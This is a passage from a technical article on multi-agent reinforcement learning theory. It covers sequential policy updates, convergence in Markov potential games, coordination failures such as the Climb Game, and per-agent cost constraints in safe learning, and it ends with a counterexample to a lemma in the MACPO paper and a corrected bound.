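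In the resulting algorithm, the agents update one after another in a random order. Each maximises its expected advantage given the new policies of the agents before it, minus a penalty for changing its own policy too much. An agent that finds no improvement can keep its old policy, for which this objective is zero, so the team's return never falls from one round to the next. Kuba and colleagues also prove that, if every order has a fixed, nonzero chance of being drawn, the policies approach Nash equilibria, where no agent can raise the return by changing its policy alone.

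An equilibrium may still be far from the best outcome. In the Climb Game, the agents earn 7 by playing (Y, Y), and either would earn less by switching alone. Sequential updates can therefore stop there, although (X, X) would earn them 11.

The proofs assume exact advantages and agents that all see the full state, but Kuba and colleagues' two practical algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, use approximations. HATRPO limits the average policy change in each agent's update, and HAPPO clips probability ratios as PPO does. Both estimate a single joint advantage and, for each agent, multiply it by the probability ratios of the agents that have already updated. Because these ratios multiply together, if nine agents have each reached 1.2, the tenth agent's data carry weights of up to 5.2, which makes its estimates noisier.

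Both algorithms let every agent have its own network, unlike IPPO and MAPPO as first tested. Kuba and colleagues show why this can matter with a game that splits the agents into two fixed halves. The agents get a reward of 1 only if everyone in one half chooses 0 and everyone in the other chooses 1. If all the agents must use the same policy and nothing distinguishes them, the best they can achieve on average is $2/2^n$ of the maximum, which is half for two agents and about 0.2% for ten.

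Agents with separate networks are still not independent learners here, because each agent needs the joint advantage and the probability ratios of the agents that updated before it. The team must therefore share a reward and have a way to coordinate training. The guarantee covers only reward, and Kuba and colleagues left safety constraints to future work.

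## What theory says about learning from local reward

Kuba and colleagues' guarantee requires agents to share a reward and update one at a time. Agents that update simultaneously, each on its own local reward, still provably converge to a Nash equilibrium if their rewards are related in a particular way, but that equilibrium can be a very poor outcome for the team.

### Equilibria and potential functions

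A product policy $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs:

$$J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \;\ge\; J^i(\tilde\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \tilde\pi^i.$$

In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The junction where a lone crossing earns 1 and a collision costs each robot 10 has three Nash equilibria ($\varepsilon = 0$). In two of them, one robot always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each robot goes with probability 1/11, and both earn zero on average.

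A potential function $\Phi$ is a single function of all the agents' policies that tracks every agent's incentives at once. Whenever one agent changes its policy alone, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's return:

$$J^i(\tilde\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \;=\; \Phi(\tilde\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - \Phi(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}).$$

Each agent's return is therefore the potential plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies, $J^i(\pi) = \Phi(\pi) + U^i(\pi^{-i})$. A Markov game with such a potential for every starting state is a Markov potential game. Any game with a team reward qualifies, because the team's return is a potential.

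Some games with local rewards are also potential games. If the robots go with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their average rewards per encounter are $p - 11pq$ and $q - 11pq$, and $\Phi = p + q - 11pq$ is a potential for both. When only $p$ changes, the extra $q$ in $\Phi$ stays constant, so $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as the first robot's average reward.

Games played over many time steps are less likely to have a potential, because the whole game can lack one even when each state has one. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two states, one that rewards only agent A and one that rewards only agent B. The agents' actions have no effect on the immediate reward, so each state has a potential when taken alone. But the actions jointly determine the next state, and whatever fixed action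 one agent chooses, the other can respond with one that moves the game to the state that rewards it. The game therefore has no equilibrium in deterministic policies. Every Markov potential game has such an equilibrium, so this game is not one. A potential is guaranteed if every state has one and the agents' actions do not influence transitions, but in most problems where robots move around, actions do influence transitions.

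### Why simultaneous steps climb the potential

Leonardos and colleagues study agents that take simultaneous policy-gradient steps. Each agent observes the state, its own actions and its own reward. Since $U^i$ does not depend on agent $i$'s policy, the agent's return and the potential $\Phi$ have the same gradient with respect to that policy. The separate steps therefore add up to one gradient step on $\Phi$, although no agent has access to $\Phi$.

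This explains why simultaneous learning made both robots worse off at the junction. If both raise their probability of going from 0.05 to 0.06, each robot's average reward falls from 0.0225 to 0.0204, but the potential rises from 0.0725 to 0.0804. The robots are moving towards an equilibrium even though both lose reward. If both jump to 0.2 instead, they overshoot and the potential falls to −0.04.

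The proof rules out overshooting with a limit on the step size,

$$\eta = \frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{2\gamma n A},$$

where $A$ is the largest number of actions any agent has. With steps of this size, every update raises the potential by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance moved. The potential cannot rise forever, so the updates must eventually become small. At that point no agent can improve much by a small change to its policy. In a single-agent problem, this implies that the policy is close to optimal, provided that the starting states give adequate coverage of the rest. With the other agents' policies held fixed, each agent does face a single-agent problem, so each is close to its best response and the team is at an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. With exact gradients this takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates.

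The step-size limit is very conservative. Leonardos and colleagues simulated eight agents choosing among four locations with $\gamma = 0.99$, for which the formula gives a step size of about $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$. With a step size of $10^{-4}$, the agents reached the expected equilibrium in all ten runs. At $10^{-3}$ they no longer converged consistently.

The proof does not guarantee that the agents reach the maximum of the potential. Two robots that start out identical and take exact, small steps climb to $p = q = 1/11$, where the gradient is zero and the potential is 0.09. The maximum is 1, reached when one robot goes and the other waits. Here, a slight difference between the robots is enough to move them towards one of the better equilibria. For some one-state potential games, researchers have proved that most starting points lead to a deterministic equilibrium, but Leonardos and colleagues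 leave the question open for Markov games.

### How much experience it takes

Real agents estimate gradients from experience, so the estimates are noisy. Leonardos and colleagues prove that on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples are then enough. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reduces this to $\varepsilon^{-5}$ and allows infinitely many states, if a linear function of known features can represent the values. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reaches $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ by having each agent blend its new gradient estimate with a corrected version of earlier ones, which reduces the noise.

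Agents that take turns learning need fewer samples than agents that learn simultaneously. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, give a sample complexity of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for Nash-CA, a turn-taking method by Song and colleagues. Taking turns keeps each agent's problem fixed while it learns, but all the agents must follow a schedule.

| Method | Who updates | Samples needed | Increase in samples when $\varepsilon$ is halved |
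|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | All at once | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 64 times |
| Ding and colleagues | All at once | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 32 times |
| Mao and colleagues | All at once | $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ | about 23 times |
| Nash-CA | One at a time | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times |

These upper bounds come from different proofs in somewhat different settings, so the gap between the last row and the others may partly reflect how hard simultaneous learning is to analyse. Mao and colleagues show that no method can do better than $\varepsilon^{-2}$, which leaves much room for improvement. Their upper bound for independent learners grows only polynomially with the number of agents and the size of each agent's action set, so it avoids the exponential growth in the number of joint actions.

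For the sample-based methods of Leonardos and Mao, the theorems guarantee only that at least one of the policies produced during training is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in expectation. It may not be the last one, and an agent that sees only its own reward cannot easily tell which one it is. The theorems also assume that every agent sees the full state and follows plain policy gradients, so they do not cover IPPO with neural networks and local observations.

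### When every agent succeeds and the team fails

Suppose two robots each have their own deliveries, and each can choose to help the other. Helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other robot 3. If they help with probabilities $h_1$ and $h_2$, their local returns are

$$J^1 = 3h_2 - h_1, \qquad J^2 = 3h_1 - h_2.$$

The team's return is the sum, $2h_1 + 2h_2$. Each way of paying the robots gives the game a different potential:

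$$\Phi_{\text{local}} = -h_1 - h_2, \qquad \Phi_{\text{team}} = 2h_1 + 2h_2.$$

| Outcome | Robot 1's reward | Robot 2's reward | Team total | $\Phi_{\text{local}}$ | $\Phi_{\text{team}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Only Robot 1 helps | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Only Robot 2 helps | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With local rewards, both robots learn to withhold help and the team gets 0, whereas with a team reward both learn to help and the team gets 4. In each case the potential has a single peak that gradient steps will find, but the local potential peaks at the worst outcome for the team.

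The decomposition $J^1 = \Phi_{\text{local}} + 4h_2$ shows why. Robot 1 benefits greatly from Robot 2's help, but that benefit is in the $4h_2$ term, which Robot 1 cannot influence, so it does not appear in Robot 1's gradient. The gradient is $-1$ whatever Robot 2 does, because helping reduces Robot 1's own reward. A shared critic that still estimated each robot's own return would not change this. But if each robot also received a fraction $w$ of the other's reward, its gradient would be $3w - 1$, and it would learn to help once $w$ exceeded one third.

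Economists measure this kind of loss by the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome for the group. Leonardos and colleagues leave open how far bounds on the price of anarchy extend to Markov potential games. In the helping game, the team loses everything it could have gained, so the existence of a potential is not enough to guarantee a bound. Mao and colleagues prove a performance bound for a subclass they call smooth potential games, but it compares each agent's return with that agent's return at the potential's maximum. With local rewards, that maximum may be the outcome in which nobody helps.

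### Why a team reward may not be enough

With a team reward, the potential is highest at the team's best outcome, but the lower peaks remain. The standard demonstration is the Climb Game, in which both agents earn 11 for (X, X). *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced it as the climbing game.

Lyu and colleagues give each action's average payoff for both agents when the partner chooses at random, as it roughly does early in training.

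| Action | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average | Agent 1's best case | Agent 2's best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −6.3 | −6.3 | 11 | 11 |
| Y | −7.7 | −5.7 | 7 | 7 |
| Z | 3.7 | 1.7 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents therefore drift towards Z, and this is hard to reverse because neither has a reason to switch to X first. If Agent 2 splits its remaining choices equally between Y and Z, it must play X about 65% of the time before X becomes Agent 1's best action.

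In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the learners started at (Z, Z), worth 5. Agent 2 found that Y did better against Z and switched, which raised the reward to 6. Agent 1 then switched to Y too, and they ended at the (Y, Y) equilibrium, worth 7. The agents that Lyu and colleagues trained never got past (Z, Z), which is not an equilibrium. Policy gradients may be slow to raise the probability of an action once it is close to zero, while Claus and Boutilier's learners kept exploring, at a decreasing rate.

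Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that could observe each other's actions and learned a separate value for every joint action. In simple coordination games, these agents did only slightly better than independent learners. They had learned the value of each combination, but they still chose their own actions by averaging those values over what they expected their partner to do.

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, describe the general problem, known as relative overgeneralisation. Agents prefer a worse equilibrium to a better one because each agent's action in the worse one yields more reward when paired with arbitrary actions by its partners. The problem arises only when each agent has at least three actions, which Wei and Luke suggest is one reason it seldom appears in small test problems.

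How often independent learners settle on a worse outcome depends on the penalty for failing to coordinate. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two joint actions give a reward of 10 and a safe one gives 2. If the agents aim for different 10s, they receive a penalty $k \le 0$. Against a random partner, the actions that could lead to 10 average $(10 + k)/3$ and the safe action averages 2/3, so the safe action has the higher average once $k$ falls below −8. At $k = -100$, convergence to the safe outcome is almost certain. Yet on a game of this type, Mao and colleagues' independent learners averaged a reward close to 9 over 20 runs. If every run ended at either 10 or 2, about seven in eight found a best outcome, which is much better than their theory guarantees.

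An obvious remedy is to judge an action by its best result, which makes X the clear choice in the Climb Game. The I2Q agents, which assume ideal partners, do essentially this. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applies a similar idea to MAPPO and reaches the best joint action, while ordinary MAPPO settles on a worse one. But when rewards are random, the best result an agent has seen may have been luck, so Wei and Luke's agents start out optimistic and gradually shift to averages. Optimistic agents, like the I2Q agents, may also choose different joint actions when several are tied for best. Claus and Boutilier's purely optimistic explorers did badly in the penalty game for this reason. A version that weighted its optimistic estimates by the partner's observed behaviour found a best outcome every time, but an independent learner cannot observe its partner's behaviour.

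Correlating the agents' choices can also help them find the best joint action. *AgentMixer* (2024) reports that MAPPO and HAPPO both stopped at a local optimum of the Climb Game. Its own method, which correlates the agents' policies, found the best joint action. So did MAT, in which the second agent sees the first agent's action before choosing. An agent that knows its partner's action no longer has to average over the other actions its partner could have taken.

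### Games without a potential

Learning can also be tractable when agents have opposed interests. In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium gives each player the same value, so no equilibrium is worse than another for either player. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved in 2020 that independent policy gradients find an equilibrium of such games if one agent learns much more slowly than the other. The agents don't need to communicate during training, but someone has to assign the learning rates. Ding and colleagues found a single independent method that converges in both zero-sum and fully cooperative Markov games, without the agents knowing which kind they are playing.

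Most games with local rewards are neither zero-sum nor potential games, and the general results for them are negative. Mao and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell, which shows that learning rules cannot guarantee convergence to Nash equilibria in all games if each agent adjusts without regard to the others' reward functions, as independent learners do. Knowing those functions would not make the problem easy, because computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means it belongs to a family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. Mazumdar and colleagues have constructed games with simple linear dynamics in which policy gradients can fail to converge even when they start close to an equilibrium.

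Independent learners can still reach a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint policy, possibly correlated, in which no agent would gain by deciding in advance to switch to a policy of its own. An example is tossing a coin to decide which robot crosses. Mao and colleagues give a method that finds an approximate equilibrium of this kind in any Markov game, using on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes. The agents learn separately, but afterwards they need a common random seed to carry out the correlated policy.

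Players in a coarse correlated equilibrium may not behave sensibly. Mao and colleagues cite an example in which players use only actions that are worse than some alternative, whatever the other players do. Correlation also doesn't lead the robots to help each other in the helping game. A robot that ever helps would gain by never helping, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both to withhold help.

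### Games that almost have a potential

A small difference between agents' rewards can rule out an exact potential. For example, the junction no longer has one if the penalty for a collision is 10 for one robot and 10.2 for the other. But when either robot alone changes its policy, the change in $p + q - 11.1pq$ is still within 0.1 of that robot's gain. In a Markov $\alpha$-potential game, such a function exists with an error of at most $\alpha$.

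Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, proves that independent learners, each seeing the state and its own payoff, come close to equilibrium on average in these games. He measures closeness by the Nash gap, the most any agent could gain by changing its policy alone, averaged over the training run. If agents hold their policies fixed while they collect data, the part of the gap due to limited experience shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the length of training. If they update at every step along one continuous run, it shrinks as $T^{-2/15}$. Making this part ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much training in the first case and about 32 million times as much in the second.

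The rest of the gap does not shrink with training. It depends on $\alpha$, on any systematic error in the agents' estimates, and on how much one agent's action can change the next state. The result is therefore most useful where each agent has little influence on the state. Etesami applies it to congestion games in which agents choose among shared resources, such as machines in a job queue, and each resource's condition evolves independently of the others.

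Other work replaces the potential assumption with a restriction on the dynamics. In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026), each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, while its reward may depend on everyone's. Agents see only their own state, action and payoff. Each agent's average regret, which is how much more it could have earned on average by following any one fixed policy throughout, shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$. The training needed depends on the size of each agent's own state space instead of the much larger joint one.

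This guarantees only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. To prove convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium, Etesami adds a condition called variational stability, which in effect requires the agents' combined updates to move towards a single equilibrium from any point. Both results also assume that the effect of each agent's initial state fades over time under any policy, and that the agent keeps visiting all parts of its own state space.

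The assumption of independent dynamics suits agents that each run their own equipment and interact through prices or shared radio channels. It fails for the two robots if one can block the other's path, because a robot's next position then depends on the other's actions.

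## When limits on each agent's cost keep the whole team safe

Neither Kuba and colleagues' guarantee nor the results on local reward cover safety constraints. A safety limit differs from an equilibrium condition because it requires the team's total cost to stay under a fixed number, whichever agent causes it. If every agent keeps its own cost under its own limit, the team is sometimes safe too, but the best-known proof of safe team learning has a gap in the step from individual limits to team safety.

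### Adding up individual limits

Let $c(s, \mathbf{a})$ be the team's cost, with limit $d$, and let each agent $i$ have its own cost $c^i$ and limit $d^i$. Suppose that the individual costs together always cover the team's cost, and that the individual limits together fit inside the team's limit:

$$c(s, \mathbf{a}) \le \sum_i c^i(s, \mathbf{a}) \quad \text{for all } s, \mathbf{a}, \qquad\qquad \sum_i d^i \le d.$$

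Suppose also that every agent meets its limit under the same joint policy $\pi$, the one that the team actually runs. Then

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_i J^i_c(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_i d^i \;\le\; d.$$

The proof uses only the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so it holds for both product and correlated policies, in any environment.

Electricity is an easy case because the team's consumption is the sum of the robots' consumption. If ten robots share a daily allowance of 100 units, a limit of 10 units each keeps the team within its allowance. But a fixed split prevents trading. A robot with a long route may need 14 units on a day when its neighbour needs only 5, and the individual limits forbid this even though the team would stay within its allowance.

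All the limits must hold under the same joint policy. An engineer might overlook this and save each robot's policy at the point in training when that robot's own log looked safest, then install the saved policies together. Each robot met its limit alongside the policies its partners had when its own was saved, but nobody has tested the saved policies as a team.

Collisions are harder to handle because the collision cost, which is 1 if both robots go and 0 otherwise, can't be split exactly into costs that each depend on one robot's own action. But the individual costs only need to add up to at least the collision cost. They do if each robot has a cost of 0.5 when it goes and 0 when it doesn't, since the total is then 1 when both go and 0.5 when only one does. Limiting each robot's expected cost to 0.05 keeps the chance of a collision to at most 0.1, and it lets each robot go with probability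 0.1. If the robots go with that probability and choose independently, they collide in only 1% of encounters, compared with the 10% permitted, and exactly one robot crosses in only 18%.

It works better to give only one robot a cost for going. If that cost is 1 for Robot 1 and 0 for Robot 2, Robot 1 may go with probability 0.1 and Robot 2 may always go. They then collide in 10% of encounters, exactly the limit, and Robot 2 crosses alone in the other 90%. But this in effect gives Robot 2 the right of way, so the designer must know in advance how the robots should coordinate. The general task is to design local costs that provably match team safety, which Kushwaha and colleagues call a hard problem.

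Each robot could instead log the collisions themselves. Collisions are a joint cost, so no substitute is needed, but the robots' limits still have to add up correctly. When Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) compared individual and team constraints in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, they gave each agent the team's limit divided by the number of agents. If both robots in a collision log it in full, it counts twice in the sum of their costs, so this rule permits only half as many collisions as the team's limit does.

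### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

Logging collisions does not make it safe for both robots to learn at once. Suppose the chance that both go must be at most 0.1, and each robot currently goes with probability 0.1, so the chance that both go is 0.01. If Robot 2 stays at 0.1, Robot 1 can raise its own probability to 1, and the chance that both go rises only to the limit. Robot 2 can do the same if Robot 1 stays at 0.1, but if both make this change at once, they collide every time.

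To see what each robot misses, let Robot 1 raise its probability by $x$ and Robot 2 by $y$. The chance that both go becomes

$$(0.1 + x)(0.1 + y) \;=\; 0.01 + 0.1x + 0.1y + xy.$$

Robot 1's calculation includes only $0.1x$, and Robot 2's only $0.1y$. With $x = y = 0.9$, each calculation gives an increase of 0.09, which is all the room left under the limit. Together the two increases total 0.18, twice the room available, and the interaction term $xy$, which neither calculation includes, adds another 0.81. Giving each robot half the room stops them from both using all of it, but their calculations still omit the interaction. Each robot could then raise its probability of going to 0.55, and both would go in 30% of encounters.

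| Rule | Robot 1 goes | Robot 2 goes | Both go | Exactly one goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Both use the whole allowance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each uses half the allowance | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Robots take turns | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both stay under a cap of $\sqrt{0.1}$ | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 0.43 |

Taking turns to update is safe if the robot that updates later checks its limit against its partner's new policy. Once Robot 1 always goes, Robot 2 can't go more often without exceeding its limit. This check requires fresh data or a message from Robot 1, and the robot that updates first gets the whole allowance.

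With caps, the robots can update simultaneously and never communicate, because any pair of crossing probabilities up to $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$ is safe. However, someone must first work out the caps from the joint cost, and equal caps prevent many crossings. Caps of 0.2 and 0.5 are just as safe and let exactly one robot cross in half of encounters.

*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a diagram that marks a safe area for each agent and a separate joint safe area. Agents that satisfy their own constraints must also take account of the other agents' constraints to reach the joint area.

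### How MACPO is meant to work

Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) is the best-known attempt to keep a team within its cost limits at every update. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) motivate it with the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. MACPO combines constrained policy optimisation, a single-agent method that limits cost at each update, with the sequential updates that Kuba and colleagues developed for reward.

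The agents share a reward, but each agent $i$ has its own limit $d^i$ on a cost $c^i(s, a^i)$ that depends only on the state and its own action. (The method allows several costs per agent, but one is enough to explain it.) A collision depends on both robots' actions, so this cost can reflect it only one step later, if the next state includes the crash and both robots incur a cost in that state. Other agents then affect an agent's cost through the state transitions. Gu and colleagues defend this as realistic, giving the example of a car that runs a red light and disrupts traffic, which later creates hazards for others.

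In the paper's own test tasks, an agent's cost also depends on what the other agents do. In one, several agents control the joints of a single simulated robot, and an agent's cost is 1 if the robot falls over or comes within 1.8 metres of a wall. The cost formula uses the robot's position after the step, which depends on every agent's action.

MACPO judges an agent's actions by their cost advantage, $A^i_c(s, a^i)$. This is how much more the agent can expect to pay in total if it takes action $a^i$ now, compared with its average in that state, while the others follow their current policies. From data on the current joint policy $\pi$, the agent can then estimate how a new policy $\tilde\pi^i$ would change its cost:

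$$L^i_c(\tilde\pi^i) = \sum_s \mu_\pi(s) \sum_{a^i} \tilde\pi^i(a^i \mid s)\, A^i_c(s, a^i),$$

where $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the old policies, with later visits discounted. This estimate is the cost surrogate. It ignores the fact that new policies lead to different states, so the method adds a safety margin.

The margin depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small policy changes, it grows with the square of the change. Let $D(\pi^h, \tilde\pi^h)$ be the largest divergence between agent $h$'s old and new policies in any state. The central result, Lemma 4.3, is

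$$J^i_c(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; J^i_c(\pi) + L^i_c(\tilde\pi^i) + \nu^i \sum_{h=1}^{n} D(\pi^h, \tilde\pi^h), \qquad \nu^i = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s, a^i} |A^i_c(s, a^i)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

An agent's new cost is at most its old cost, plus the change predicted from its own new policy, plus a margin for how much all the agents' policies change. Gu and colleagues stress that the predicted change, called the surrogate, does not depend on the other agents' new policies. If all the policy changes are small enough, each agent should therefore be able to improve its policy by considering only its own surrogate return and costs.

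In each round, the agents update one at a time in a random order. An agent first calculates how far it may move without using up another agent's remaining room. For a teammate that has yet to update, this radius is at most

$$\frac{d^l - J^l_c(\pi)}{\nu^l} \;-\; \text{the movement already made in this round}.$$

For a teammate that has already updated, the calculation also subtracts the change that the teammate predicted in its own cost. The agent's radius $\delta^i$ is the smallest result over all teammates. If one agent is exactly at its cost limit, every agent that updates before it has a radius of zero and cannot change its policy.

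The agent then considers only policies in its safe set. These lie within the radius and also satisfy

$$J^i_c(\pi) + L^i_c(\tilde\pi^i) + \nu^i D(\pi^i, \tilde\pi^i) \;\le\; d^i - \nu^i \sum_{l \text{ before } i} D(\pi^l, \tilde\pi^l).$$

(The main text multiplies the earlier agents' movements by those agents' own coefficients, but the appendix uses $\nu^i$, as the lemma requires.) From this set, the agent picks the policy that maximises Kuba and colleagues' penalised reward objective.

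Theorem 4.4 states that the team's reward never falls from one round to the next, and that every agent stays within its cost limit. The reward never falls because, as before, an agent can always keep its old policy. Agents stay within their limits because the radii and safe sets keep the right-hand side of Lemma 4.3 below every agent's limit.

The theorem requires a feasible starting policy, although a comment in the pseudocode allows an unsafe one. It also permits only very small policy updates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest cost advantage of 1 and total cost one unit below its limit, the coefficient is 39,600. An agent choosing evenly between two actions could then raise the probability of one of them only from 0.5 to about 0.504.

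### What the neural versions leave out

The exact procedure requires the KL divergence in every possible state, which is impractical for large problems. MACPO's neural version therefore limits the average divergence over sampled states to a fixed $\delta$. It also drops the margin terms from the cost constraint, leaving

$$J^i_c(\pi) + L^i_c(\tilde\pi^i) \le d^i.$$

The practical method omits the safety margin that the exact procedure reserves for changes in other agents' policies. It estimates advantages with learned critics, and uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. After solving this simplified problem, it tries progressively smaller steps until one improves the sampled reward and meets the sampled constraint. If the approximate problem has no feasible solution, the agent takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing its cost.

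*SafeDiSTL* (2026) lists sampling error, local approximation and the finite search for a step size as reasons why practical updates do not guarantee that every trajectory meets the constraint. Zhao and colleagues report that MACPO's updates often become infeasible and that the recovery steps sometimes waste samples.

Their own method avoids much of this computation. For each agent, it first finds the best new policy without regard to what a neural network can represent:

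$$\pi^{i*}(a^i \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi^i(a^i \mid s)\, \exp\!\left\{\frac{A(s, a^i) - \lambda A^i_c(s, a^i)}{\tau}\right\}.$$

Here $A(s, a^i)$ is the action's reward advantage given the new policies of the agents that have already updated, $\lambda$ sets the penalty on cost, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the policy favours the best actions. The method then trains the network to match this policy. In practice, Zhao and colleagues fix $\tau$ and raise $\lambda$ when the agent exceeds its cost limit, much as in a Lagrange multiplier method. Their worst-case guarantee relies on MACPO's cost lemma.

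MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu and colleagues introduced alongside MACPO, replaces each agent's cost constraint with a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. Each agent multiplies its cost advantage by its multiplier, subtracts the result from its reward advantage, and uses the difference as the advantage in PPO's clipped objective. Despite its name, the algorithm updates agents one at a time, as HAPPO does.

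The multipliers reset to zero every round, and in the experiments each agent had only five gradient steps to adjust its policy and multiplier. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too few early in training. The paper's abstract attributes the guarantee to both algorithms, but the proof covers only the exact procedure.

### Testing the lemma on a passive agent

A small example shows that even the exact procedure, which avoids the approximation errors common in neural methods, is not safe.

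There are two states, A and B. The game starts in A, and B is absorbing, which means that the game never leaves it. Agent 1 has only one action and pays 1 for every step spent in B. Agent 2 pays nothing, and while the game is in A, it moves the game to B with probability $p$ at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, Agent 1's expected total cost is

$$J^1_c = \frac{9p}{0.1 + 0.9p}.$$

When Agent 2 raises $p$ from 0 to 0.1, Agent 1's cost rises from 0 to about 4.7. Agent 1 has only one action, whose expected cost always equals the agent's average, so Agent 1's cost advantage is zero in both states. Its surrogate is therefore zero, and so is its coefficient $\nu^1$, which multiplies the term for changes in all agents' policies. The right-hand side of Lemma 4.3 is then $0 + 0 + 0$, which is less than Agent 1's new cost, so the lemma as printed is false.

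The error is at the start of the proof in the appendix. Gu and colleagues apply the single-agent trust-region bound to the whole team, treating the joint policy as one policy. This is valid, but it requires the advantage of the joint action, $A^i_c(s, \mathbf{a})$, which measures how all the agents' actions together affect agent $i$'s cost. The proof instead uses $A^i_c(s, a^i)$, which averages over the other agents' old policies. This substitution removes any effect of their new policies, and the later steps cannot restore it.

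Kushwaha and colleagues restate the lemma from the 2023 journal version with the same surrogate and coefficient. Like Zhao and colleagues, *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) bases its safety guarantee on a cost bound that it credits to the 2023 article.

The safety half of Theorem 4.4 fails along with the lemma. Suppose the team receives a reward of 1 for each step in B, Agent 1's cost limit is 1, and Agent 2 starts with $p = 0.01$, which gives Agent 1 a cost of about 0.83. Agent 2's radius is the gap between Agent 1's limit and its cost, divided by a coefficient of zero, so there is no limit on how far Agent 2's policy may move. The reward penalty still keeps each update small, but each update raises $p$ a little. On about the ninth update, $p$ passes 0.0123 and Agent 1's cost exceeds its limit.

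This does not depend on dividing by zero. If Agent 1 had a second action that cost 0.001 more and chose each action half the time, its coefficient would be 0.18, still far too small to restrain Agent 2.

The proof that reward never falls uses the correct joint advantage, but it assumes that each agent's old policy is in its safe set. This may no longer be true once a teammate has pushed an agent over its cost limit.

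The neural versions have the same problem. Agent 2's update constrains only its own costs, so Agent 2 learns nothing about the harm to Agent 1. Agent 1 can observe its cost rising but has no action that would reduce it, so a recovery step by Agent 1 would not help. This problem is unlikely to appear in tasks where several agents control one robot. Aydeniz and colleagues treat individual and team constraints as equivalent in those tasks because every agent moves a part of the same body.

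### Repairing the bound

The correct bound uses the joint-action advantage in both places:

$$J^i_c(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; J^i_c(\pi) + \sum_s \mu_\pi(s) \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \tilde\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, A^i_c(s, \mathbf{a}) + \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,\mathbf{a}} |A^i_c(s, \mathbf{a})|}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sum_{h=1}^n D(\pi^h, \tilde\pi^h).$$

In the example, the old policies keep the game in A forever, which amounts to 10 discounted visits. A move to B adds a total of 9 to Agent 1's cost, and the new policy makes that move with probability 0.1. The new surrogate is therefore $10 \times 0.1 \times 9 = 9$, which is above the actual increase of 4.7. With the margin added, the bound is about 350. This is correct but would be of little use for choosing a step, because Agent 1's cost could never exceed 9.

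A larger coefficient on the KL terms would not rescue the original surrogate. When Agent 2 makes a small change to a policy that already uses both its actions, Agent 1's cost changes in proportion, whereas the divergence shrinks with the square of the change. For a small enough update, the cost therefore outgrows any fixed multiple of the divergence. One can keep the original surrogate by using the coefficient from the corrected bound and adding a term that is linear in the other agents' changes:

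$$\frac{2 \max_{s,\mathbf{a}} |A^i_c(s, \mathbf{a})|}{1-\gamma} \sum_{h \ne i} \text{TV}(\pi^h, \tilde\pi^h),$$

where TV is each agent's largest total variation in any state.

The printed lemma is correct in two special cases. In the first, only agent $i$ changes its policy, so the other agents' old and new policies are the same. In the second, the other agents' current actions don't affect agent $i$'s expected future cost. Robots on separate tracks, each reacting only to its own track, would satisfy the second condition, but a theory of team safety adds little there because the robots don't affect each other.

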